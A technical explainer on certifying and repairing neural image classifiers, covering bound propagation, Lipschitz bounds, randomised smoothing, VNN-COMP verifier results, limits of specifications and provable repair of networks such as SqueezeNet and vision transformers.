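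One remedy is to bound each ReLU from above with a straight line, which preserves its dependence on the input. For t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is at most (1 + t)/2 and ReLU(−t) is at most (1 − t)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. If t is positive or zero, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 1, so the gap is at least 0.5. If t is negative, the roles are reversed and the same bound holds. Since the two cases cover every possible t, the label is safe.

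The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines both remedies. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its main components, which work together roughly as follows:

1. Compute a range for the input of every ReLU. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU acts as a linear function and needs no approximation.
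2. Enclose each remaining ReLU between two straight lines. The slope of the lower line is adjustable, and the program tunes these slopes to make the final bound as high as possible.
3. Substitute the lines backwards through the layers until the lower bound on each logit gap is a linear function of the pixels. Its minimum over a box is easy to find, because each pixel value goes to whichever end of its range lowers the bound.
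4. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, stop, because the label is proved. Otherwise, choose an undecided ReLU, split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bound each one again with the extra condition.

Most verifiers also search for a counterexample, an input in the set with a different label, because a single one settles the question.

Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the question can be answered exactly. Splitting therefore gives an answer eventually, but each split can double the number of cases. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists this kind of question about ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian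 that, under a standard assumption, the problem stays hard on average even after random noise is added to every weight.

### Lipschitz bounds

The second route replaces the case analysis with a single number for the whole network. The logits have a Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by a distance d never moves the list of logits by more than L × d. As Kalita and Singh proved, a label can flip only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. Within radius r, that length is at most L × r, so the label cannot change if

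r < logit margin / (√2 × L)

With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the certified radius is 3/(10√2), or about 0.21.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that once L is known, computing the certificate takes only one run of the network. Doubling the last layer's weights and constants changes the confidence but leaves the certificate the same, because the margin and L both double.

A small enough L is hard to find. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, so researchers commonly multiply the constants of the layers instead. The product is often far too large because it assumes that every layer receives a change in the direction it stretches most, which rarely happens in all layers at once.

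Researchers can train a network to keep the bound small. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified bound of 140.6 and an accuracy of 96.5% for an ordinary MNIST network, and a bound of 10.3 and an accuracy of 97.8% for a network trained under a constraint. A margin of 3 would give a radius of 0.015 in the first network and 0.21 in the second. However, a constrained network may also have smaller margins, which would reduce this advantage because the radius depends on the ratio of margin to bound.

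Hu and colleagues go further and build the network from layers whose constant is exactly 1, so the product of the constants stays at 1 however many layers there are. They mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Filters that slide over the image are harder to include. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly change its sign, so their network uses plain shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions. The largest versions have one to two billion weights, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

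### Randomised smoothing

The third route changes the classifier. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

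r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The formula comes from the worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and the cloud moves with the image. For a given p, the winning label loses its majority soonest if the network's boundary is flat and the image moves straight toward it. The label then loses its majority when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, which takes a move of Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations.

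Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the winning label. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.15. The guarantee is statistical, with up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that sampling produced too high a bound on p. The number of samples also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.91.

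Random noise can support a certificate even though random changes usually miss a nearby boundary, because the certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The original network may still have a flip point at a distance of 0.01, but a flip there affects too few noisy copies to change the majority.

Smoothing works only if the network can classify noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, measuring the size of a change to an image as the sum of the absolute changes to its pixel values. At a radius of 0.5, the best of these methods certified correct labels for 69.8% of images with a network trained on noisy images, but for 10.2% with one trained normally, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The paper also proposes replacing much of the sampling with a calculation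 and reports that this makes certification nearly ten times faster.

The certified radius may be much smaller than the true distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to the formula's worst-case assumption. This assumption does not account for any limit on how abruptly the network's output can change. The rest of the gap could be real weakness that the attacks failed to find.

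### Certificates for wrong labels

None of the three calculations uses the correct label. If a network with a Lipschitz constant of 10 classifies an image of an "8" as a "3" with a margin of 3, the formula certifies the label "3" within a radius of 0.21. The certificate is valid even though the label is wrong, because it proves only that the prediction stays the same within that radius.

Errors near a decision boundary can receive only small certificates. The misread "8" from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network had a flip point at a distance of 0.16, so no valid certificate there could reach 0.21. Errors far from the boundary can receive large certificates, so a large certified radius does not show that the label is right. Neither does a large boundary distance or a conformal no-flip certificate.

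To keep stable errors from counting as successes, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and can certify at a stated radius. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and can certify 60 of those, along with 5 of its 10 errors. Its certified accuracy is 60%, which excludes the five certified errors but does not show that they exist.

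Published definitions of certified accuracy sometimes leave out the condition that the prediction must be correct. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) describes certified accuracy as the share of test images whose certified radius reaches the threshold. This matches the usual definition only if every wrong prediction counts as having a radius of zero.

### What current verifiers can handle

The main public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. In 2026, 13 tools competed on up to 3,373 questions in the main track, each with a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues weighted all 24 benchmarks equally and ranked alpha-beta-CROWN first with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814.

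The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on five image benchmarks.

| Images and networks | Weights per network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
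| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves much less to prove than changes to all 150,528 values. The transformers are tiny by current standards and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, yet more than a third of their questions remained undecided after 100 seconds each. The rates also depend on how the designers chose the questions. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, they removed images that a simple bounding method could handle, so a random sample would be easier.

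A verifier is a program and can contain mistakes. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 questions and received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, which is reason to be cautious about its perfect score here. The competition could penalise a false proof only if another tool produced a counterexample. The designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

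Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also make it easier to trust tools whose code people did not write. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up, created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and none of its answers drew a penalty.

A correct proof usually applies to an idealised network with exact arithmetic. The computer running the network rounds its results, so the prediction for an image very close to the boundary can depend on the software and the order of the calculations.

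### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

One of the 2026 benchmarks uses convolutional networks that were trained to make proofs easier and that its designer presents as state of the art. The radius in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. "Undecided" means that alpha-beta-CROWN reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds.

| Images | Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
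|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first row, 17.5% of the images are classified correctly but not certified. At most 6.58% are undecided, so at least 10.9% have a counterexample, an almost identical image that the network misclassifies. The undecided cases matter more in the second row, where the true share of images classified correctly and robustly lies between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network, and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wide network's lower score may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier.

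Training a network for these guarantees lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. The ordinary ResNet-18 described at the start classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the networks trained for a radius of 8/255 classified about 57% correctly.

Results for Euclidean distance are ranked separately. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt outperforms earlier Lipschitz networks in both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and raises certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to eight percentage points. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported that smoothing reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. They used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy of the image before classifying it.

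A high certified accuracy may simply reflect a small radius. In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, the best smoothed network has a certified accuracy of 79.8% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 8/255. That radius allows one pixel value to change by 8/255 only if all the others stay fixed. The box of radius 8/255 in the table allows all 3,072 values to change by that much at once, a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74.

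Even a Euclidean radius of 1 is small for an ImageNet photograph. Brightening the patch in the earlier example changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 43. People would still recognise the object in most photographs altered like this, but the certificate does not cover changes this large.

### Images that people read differently within the certified radius

Certifying larger radii would cover more images, but a large enough ball contains images that people would put in another class.

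In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits by hand and with a program, changing no pixel by more than the radius for which a network had certified robustness. People asked to label the altered images often saw a different digit, but the network kept the original label, as the certificate guaranteed.

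A certificate can guarantee an error if its radius is too large. At a radius of 0.4, each pixel can change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A white "3" on a black background has two gaps on its left side. An attacker can draw strokes of brightness 0.4 across the gaps and dim the original strokes to 0.6. The old and new strokes are then almost equally bright, and a person may read the result as an "8", but a network certified for "3" at this radius must still answer "3". At a radius of 0.5, the boxes around all digits contain the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier can be both correct and certified on two different digits.

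This is the excessive invariance described in the previous section, now with a proof that the network's classification stays the same under a change that people consider decisive. Certificates at small radii mostly avoid this problem, because a change of 2/255 per pixel will rarely alter what people see in a clear image. But a single radius cannot fit every kind of change. Joining the gaps in a "3" with a few strokes turns it into an "8", while shifting the whole digit by two pixels changes many more values and leaves it a "3".

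### Why no formula describes an "8"

A specification has a condition on the input and a requirement on the output. In digit recognition, it is easy to write the requirement that the logit for "8" must be the highest. The condition should be "the image looks like an 8 to a person", but nobody has a formula for that. Local robustness replaces it with "the image is within distance r of this example, which people labelled 8". This condition is precise enough for a proof, but it covers only images within r of one that someone has already labelled.

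We could train a second network to decide which images look like an "8" and use it as the condition. A verifier could then, in principle, prove that the two networks agree, but the second network may make the same errors as the first.

Some specifications come closer to the changes that people ignore. One VNN-COMP benchmark connects a network that generates slanted versions of a digit to an MNIST classifier. The verifier has to prove that the classifier correctly labels every image the generator can produce from a given range of settings. Several tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which may not include every way real handwriting slants.

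Another benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how an image changes as the camera moves. Alpha-beta-CROWN resolved 93 of 100 questions with proofs and six with counterexamples. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, so the proofs provide little evidence about viewing an object from a different angle.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, take the opposite approach and look for specifications inside the network. Their tool works in four steps:

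1. Run the network on many images and record the neurons in a late layer, either as values or only as on or off.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records. Each branch that ends in a single outcome becomes a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the label is 2".
3. Test the rule on new images.
4. Ask the verifier Marabou to prove the rule for all inputs in a box around the images that follow it. If this fails, narrow the region and try again.

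The last attempt in step 4 covers a single image and always succeeds, so the size of the proved region matters more than whether a proof exists.

On an MNIST network, one rule for correctly recognised "2"s used a layer of 32 neurons and held for 917 training images. Of the new images that matched the rule, 94.7% were correctly classified "2"s, but the rule covered only 18.4% of all correctly classified "2"s. Another rule, for misclassified images, matched 54 in the training data. On new images, it found 30% of the errors, and 80% of the images it flagged were errors. The network's internal activity therefore holds some information about its errors, although a result for one small digit classifier may not extend to larger networks.

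Marabou can prove that a neuron pattern leads to the label "2", because the pattern and the label are both parts of the network, but it cannot prove that every image with this pattern shows a 2. Gopinath and colleagues therefore obtain a formal description of what the network does, and whether the network is right still has to be tested on labelled images.

Concept-based specifications try to state rules in human terms. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) write rules about named features of an image, such as a rule that whenever the network predicts "truck", the image must match "wheels" better than "wings". To give these words a mathematical meaning, they use CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and learn a map from the classifier's features to CLIP's. They can then check a rule by calculation. The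 guarantee applies to a wheel as CLIP represents it and the map translates it, so an error in CLIP or in the map can make a proved rule false for real images.

### Proving limits on confidence

Nobody can specify the right label for every image, so some researchers prove limits on confidence instead. The Lipschitz bound provides one such limit. With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, moving the input by 0.1 changes the margin by at most 0.1 × 10√2, or about 1.4. In a two-class network, this keeps the confidence between 83% and 98.8%. The bound rules out a sudden jump to near-certainty, but it doesn't prevent the network from being confidently wrong about the original input.

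Stronger limits are possible for images from outside the task. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2020) combines a classifier with two simple density models, one for images from the task and one for other images. The further an input lies from the training data, the more the second model outweighs the first, and the closer the prediction moves to equal probabilities for all classes. This provably removes the high confidence that ordinary ReLU networks show far from the training data, and gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around an unfamiliar image.

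ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein presented in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2022), replaces the density models with a small network that estimates the probability q that an image belongs to the task. With K classes, the combined prediction is

p(class k) = q × (classifier's probability for k) + (1 − q)/K

The classifier's own probability cannot exceed 1, so the confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K. Suppose interval bounds prove that q stays below 0.1 for every image in a box around a photograph from outside the task. With ten classes, the confidence is then below 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 19% throughout the box, whatever probabilities the classifier outputs.

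Only the small network needs verification, so little accuracy is lost. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein explain that an earlier method, which gave similar guarantees for the whole classifier, was hard to train and lost considerable accuracy. ProoD's formula multiplies all class probabilities by the same number and adds the same amount to each, so combining the networks doesn't change the most probable class as long as q is above zero. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from how the classifier was trained.

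The limit lowers confidence on real images that the small network mistakes for images from outside the task. If q is 0.6 for an unusual but genuine "8", the confidence cannot exceed 64%, even if the classifier correctly gives "8" a probability of 100%. For a clear "8" that the classifier labels as a "3", the small network should give a q close to 1, because the image belongs to the task. The limit is then close to 100%, so the confident error remains.

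## Repairing chosen images with a guarantee

A person can often see that a label is wrong even though formal verification has no way to check this. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows a photograph of a fox squirrel that a network labels "sea lion" with 99% confidence. "The network must label this image 'fox squirrel'" is a complete specification, although nobody can write a formula for all images of squirrels. An engineer can try to change the network's weights so that it provably meets this requirement.

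Pointwise repair does this for a finite list of images. Let Δ be the list of changes to the weights. The task is to

minimise the size of Δ

subject to z_y(x) ≥ z_k(x) + m for every listed image x, its right label y and every other class k.

The logits come from the changed network, and m is a small positive number that rules out ties. The list may also include images that the network already classifies correctly, so that their classifications stay correct. Keeping Δ small is meant to limit the effect on images outside the list.

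Retraining and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to correct errors. Retraining starts again with the corrected images added to the original training data, which may be private or lost. Fine-tuning continues training the existing network on the corrected images alone. If fine-tuning fails, the engineer can't tell whether a different learning rate would have worked or whether no solution exists.

An engineer can easily check whether a repair works on a finite list of images by running the changed network on each one. It is harder to find a change that works, or to prove that none exists.

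### Efficacy, drawdown and repair generalisation

Three measures describe the result of a repair:

- Efficacy is the repaired network's accuracy on the listed images. A pointwise repair must reach 100%.
- Drawdown is the accuracy before the repair minus the accuracy after it, on images unrelated to the listed ones. Lower is better, and a negative value means that accuracy rose.
- Repair generalisation is the accuracy after the repair minus the accuracy before it, on images that resemble the listed ones but are not in the list. Higher is better.

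A useful repair must generalise to similar images, as well as have high efficacy and low drawdown. A program could store the listed images and their correct labels in a table, and use the old network for every other image. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) tested such a table. It had 100% efficacy and zero drawdown, but its repair generalisation was also zero, because a slightly different photograph of a listed squirrel, for example, is not in the table.

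Drawdown is a net figure. If a repair introduces errors on 300 of 10,000 images and corrects errors on 250 others, the drawdown is only 0.5 percentage points.

### A small repair that breaks another image

The simplest repairs change only the last layer, where logits are weighted sums of features. For example, suppose a network has two features and two classes, "a" and "b". The gap, which is the logit of "a" minus the logit of "b", is a sum of the features with weights (1, 1) and no added constant. Three images with features (3, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) each have a gap of 3, so the network labels all three "a" at 95% confidence, although the third is a "b".

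To correct it, we need a change Δ to the weights that lowers its gap from 3 to, say, −0.1. In terms of Euclidean length, the most efficient change points exactly opposite to the image's features:

Δ = −3.1 × (2, 1) / (2² + 1²) = (−1.24, −0.62)

The new weights are (−0.24, 0.38). The third image now has a gap of −0.1 and the right label. The image at (1, 2) keeps its label with a gap of 0.52, but the gap of the image at (3, 0) falls to −0.72, so the network now mislabels it.

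By the same calculation, the repair changes the gap of any other image with features ψ by Δ · ψ, which is −3.1 × (2, 1) · ψ / 5. Among images with feature vectors of equal length, the gap changes most for those whose features point in a direction similar to the repaired image's. The repair may correct such images if they are really "b", which raises repair generalisation, or break them if they are really "a", which raises drawdown. A ResNet-18's features are never negative, so this kind of change can only push images toward "b".

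A repaired image ends up close to the boundary, because the smallest change stops as soon as it meets the requirement. At a gap of −0.1, the network labels the third image "b" with a confidence of only 52%. An engineer could ask for 95% instead, but that takes a larger change:

| Features | Right label | Original gap | Gap after the smallest repair | Gap after a repair to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
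| (3, 0) | a | 3 | −0.72 | −4.2 |
| (1, 2) | a | 3 | 0.52 | −1.8 |
| (2, 1) | b | 3 | −0.1 | −3 |

The more confident repair breaks both of the other images.

The result also depends on how we measure the size of a change. Repair programs usually minimise either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, because standard solvers handle these easily. Minimising the sum changes only the first weight and gives (−0.55, 1), so again only the image at (3, 0) becomes an error. Minimising the largest change lowers both weights equally, to about −0.033. All three gaps are then −0.1, so both "a" images become errors.

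### When no last-layer repair exists

If we add the first two images to the list, so that the repair must keep them labelled "a", then no repair of the last layer exists, even with an added constant. The features (2, 1) lie halfway between (3, 0) and (1, 2). The gap is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. If the gap is positive at both ends, it is also positive at the midpoint, and the network labels the midpoint "a".

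More generally, a last-layer repair with two classes is impossible if some weighted average of the "a" images' features equals some weighted average of the "b" images' features. This is unlikely for a short list of images in a network with many features. With 512 features and an added constant, the last layer can produce any chosen gaps for up to 513 images, and so can fit even random labels, unless the images' features satisfy an exact linear relation. Being able to repair a short list is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about the objects.

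Changing an earlier layer can remove the obstacle, because it changes the features. If this moved the third image's features from (2, 1) to (1, 1) and left those of the other two images unchanged, the weights (1, 1) with an added constant of −2.5 would give gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which classify all three images correctly.

### Decoupled networks

Earlier layers are much harder to repair because of the ReLUs that follow them. Changing a weight alters the numbers that the ReLUs pass on, but it may also switch some ReLUs on or off, and then the logits no longer depend on the weight in a simple way. Finding a repair of even one such layer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Sotoudeh and Thakur mention an exact method that Goldberger, Katz and colleagues published in 2020. On a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, it had repaired only three inputs after running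 for a few days.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input t. For positive t, its output is

ReLU(u × t − 1) − ReLU(v × t)

with both weights, u and v, equal to 1. The output is −0.5 at t = 0.5 and −1 at t = 1.5. Suppose it should lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first input, and between −0.2 and 0 at the second.

At t = 0.5, the first ReLU is off, so the output is −0.5v. At t = 1.5, both ReLUs are on, so it is 1.5u − 1 − 1.5v. If the ReLUs stayed in these states, the requirements would be simple inequalities, and the change with the smallest sum would be v = 1.6 and u = 2.133. But the larger u switches the first ReLU on at t = 0.5, which makes the output there −0.73 instead of −0.8, so the repair fails.

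Their solution is to run two copies of the network side by side, which they call a decoupled network:

1. The first copy, the activation channel, keeps all the original weights. Its only job is to determine which ReLUs are on for a given input.
2. The second copy, the value channel, computes the logits. Each of its ReLUs takes its on or off state from the matching ReLU in the first copy, whatever number it receives.
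3. The repair changes weights only in the value channel, and only in one layer.

With u = 2.133 and v = 1.6 in the value channel, the first ReLU stays off at t = 0.5 because it was off in the original network. The outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, as required.

Before any repair, the two copies are identical and the decoupled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. After a change Δ to one layer of the value channel, the logits for an image x are exactly

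new logits = old logits + J × Δ

where J is a table of slopes, with one row for each class and one column for each weight in the layer. In an ordinary network, this formula is only a first-order approximation. It is exact here because every step after the changed layer is linear once the ReLU states are fixed. The method also works with smooth nonlinear functions, which the value channel replaces with their tangent lines at the points given by the activation channel.

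The requirements on the logits are now linear inequalities in Δ. Minimising the size of Δ under such inequalities is a linear program, a standard problem that software can solve efficiently. The solver either returns the smallest change to that layer that satisfies every inequality or proves that no such change exists. With nine classes, each image adds eight inequalities, so a list of 752 images gives 6,016.

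Such a proof rules out only decoupled repairs of that one layer. Repairing another layer may still work, as may a method that lets ReLUs switch on or off. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs on a line in the same linear region. The decoupled method fails there for the same reason as in the midpoint example, although there is an ordinary network that meets the requirements.

The logits of an ordinary network change continuously, so two classes must tie wherever the label changes. Decoupling can make the logits jump, which allows the label to change without a tie. In the one-input example, the repaired output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at t = 1, where the activation channel switches a ReLU on.

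### Natural images that people find easy

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 weights. They kept only nine of its ImageNet classes, and the resulting network correctly classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary validation images from those classes.

The images to repair came from Natural Adversarial Examples (also known as ImageNet-A), a collection of clear, unaltered photographs, so the errors are on images that people find easy. The nine classes contain 752 of these images, and SqueezeNet classified only 18.6% of them correctly. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not report how many of the errors were confident.

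They tried to repair lists of 100, 200, 400 and 752 images, using each of ten layers separately. With up to 400 images, every layer had a repair. With all 752, the solver found repairs for seven layers, proved that two had none and ran out of time on the remaining one.

For the full list, drawdown ranged from 5.3 to 58.8 percentage points, depending on which layer was repaired. Repairing early layers tended to do the most damage, so Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest starting with later ones.

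They compared the repairs with two kinds of fine-tuning. The first changed all layers and continued until every listed image was correct. The second changed one layer, penalized large changes and stopped when accuracy began to drop on a held-out quarter of the list. The table shows results from the best layer for the repair and for single-layer fine-tuning, and from the better of two settings for full fine-tuning.

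| Listed images | Repair: drawdown | Repair: time | Full fine-tuning: drawdown | Full fine-tuning: time | Single-layer fine-tuning: efficacy | Single-layer fine-tuning: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 min 39 s | 8.2 | 9 min 24 s | 24% | −0.7 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 | 26 min 35 s | 21.5% | −0.4 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4 min 45 s | 11.1 | 1 h 9 min | 21.3% | −0.4 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8 min 28 s | 13.4 | 2 h 33 min | 19.4% | −0.4 |

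The repair and full fine-tuning both corrected every listed image, but the repair lost less than half as much accuracy on ordinary images. Single-layer fine-tuning lost no accuracy on them but corrected almost none of the errors.

The reported figures make the repair look somewhat better than it is. Each percentage point of drawdown represents only about five validation images, and Sotoudeh and Thakur used those same images to pick the best layer. The reported times also cover only that layer. An engineer would find it by repairing all ten layers in turn, which took over four hours for the full list.

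Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on what the network will be used for. The repair corrected about 612 known errors, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 points, which means about 530 extra errors per 10,000 images. If photographs like those in the list are rare, the repaired network may make more errors overall than the original.

The experiment did not measure whether repairs generalised, because Sotoudeh and Thakur saw no common feature among the images that a repair could extend to. The single-layer fine-tuning result hints that they were right. Fine-tuning stopped once accuracy on held-out images began to fall, and by then it had barely improved on the original 18.6%. Training on some of these photographs apparently did little for the others, although the penalty on large changes may also have limited the improvement.

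The repair guarantees the listed label even when that label is wrong. Guo's annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample of ImageNet-A images. If the rate is the same in these nine classes, the full repair guarantees the wrong answer for about 75 of the 752 images.

### Foggy digits

The second image experiment does measure repair generalisation. It uses a small three-layer network that correctly classifies 96.5% of the MNIST test set but only 19.5% of the same digits with artificial fog added. Each item to repair is a line of images running from a clear digit to its foggy version, with every density of fog in between. The line contains infinitely many images, but for a ReLU network the requirement reduces to a finite list of points, as the next section explains. A hundred lines give 16,024 points.

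Sotoudeh and Thakur measured drawdown on 10,000 clear test digits and repair generalisation on 10,000 foggy ones. The table gives both in percentage points. In this experiment, fine-tuning used points sampled from the lines, with a learning rate of 0.05 or 0.01.

| Lines | Method | Drawdown | Repair generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Repair of layer 2 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 1 min 55 s |
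| 10 | Repair of layer 3 | 5.7 | 32.1 | 1.7 s |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 s |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 0.6 s |
| 100 | Repair of layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| 100 | Repair of layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18.4 s |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3.1 s |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 s |

The repair generalised well because fog changes all the digits in a similar way. After layer 3 was repaired with 100 lines, the network classified 65.5% of foggy test digits correctly.

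With ten lines, the repair of layer 2 was better than either kind of fine-tuning on both measures. With a hundred lines, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate raised accuracy on foggy digits to 79.5%, with slightly more drawdown than the repair of layer 2 and less than the repair of layer 3. The smallest change to the weights therefore does not always generalise best. However, fine-tuning gave no guarantee for the images between its sampled points, and it was sensitive to its settings. With 50 lines and the higher learning rate, it never settled on a solution and ended with accuracy close to chance.

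Tao and colleagues later applied the decoupled method to 100 separate foggy digits instead of lines. Across three networks, repair generalisation ranged from 6.6 to 23.3 points and drawdown from 2.1 to 9.6, so the good results above do not hold for every network.

### Repairing vision transformers

The decoupled method needs a lot of memory for large networks. For a layer with a million weights and a network with a thousand classes, the table J has a billion entries for each image. Tao and colleagues tried to repair 50 ImageNet-A images on two large ImageNet networks, ResNet152 and VGG19. The decoupled method ran out of memory, but their own method succeeded.

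*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) returns to repairing the last layer. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another through many nonlinear steps, but their last layer still computes weighted sums of features. Repairing that layer therefore takes a linear program like the one in the two-feature example, without decoupling.

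Even this program is large. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its last layer has 769,000 weights and constants. A list of 700 images adds 699,300 inequalities, because each image's right class must beat 999 others. Nawas and colleagues reduce the program as follows:

1. Collect the classes that occur as right labels in the list.
2. Allow changes only to these classes' rows of weights and constants.
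3. For each image, require the new logit of the right class to exceed the new logits of the other collected classes.
4. Also require it to exceed the highest logit that the image had before the repair.

The last step covers all the remaining classes at once, because their logits do not change and so cannot exceed the old maximum. When the 700 images come from 14 classes, the reduced program has only 10,766 unknowns and 9,800 inequalities. It took 261 seconds, compared with 28,115 for the full version, and the two repairs were almost equally good. The full version ran out of memory on longer lists of images, while the reduced one handled 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds.

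For their main experiment, Nawas and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with artificial fog, frost, snow or extra brightness. They made 500 variants for each class from five photographs by combining the four effects with five levels of severity and five small rotations, so a list of 2,000 images comes from only 20 photographs. The networks initially classified between 16% and 24% of the listed images correctly.

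They compared the linear program with fine-tuning the last layer and with a combination, which fine-tunes for one round and then corrects the remaining errors with the linear program. They measured drawdown on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and repair generalisation on similar variants of 45 other photographs per class. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Network | Listed images | Method | Drawdown | Repair generalisation | Time |
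|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 2,000 | Linear program | 0.01 | 43.8 | 440 s |
| ViT-L/32 | 2,000 | Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.22 | 53.4 | 537 s |
| ViT-L/32 | 2,000 | Combination | 0.08 | 49.1 | 541 s |
| ViT-L/32 | 2,000 | Fine-tuning of all layers | 76.8 | 24.7 | 8,502 s |
| ViT-L/32 | 10,000 | Linear program | 0.02 | 31.7 | 3,095 s |
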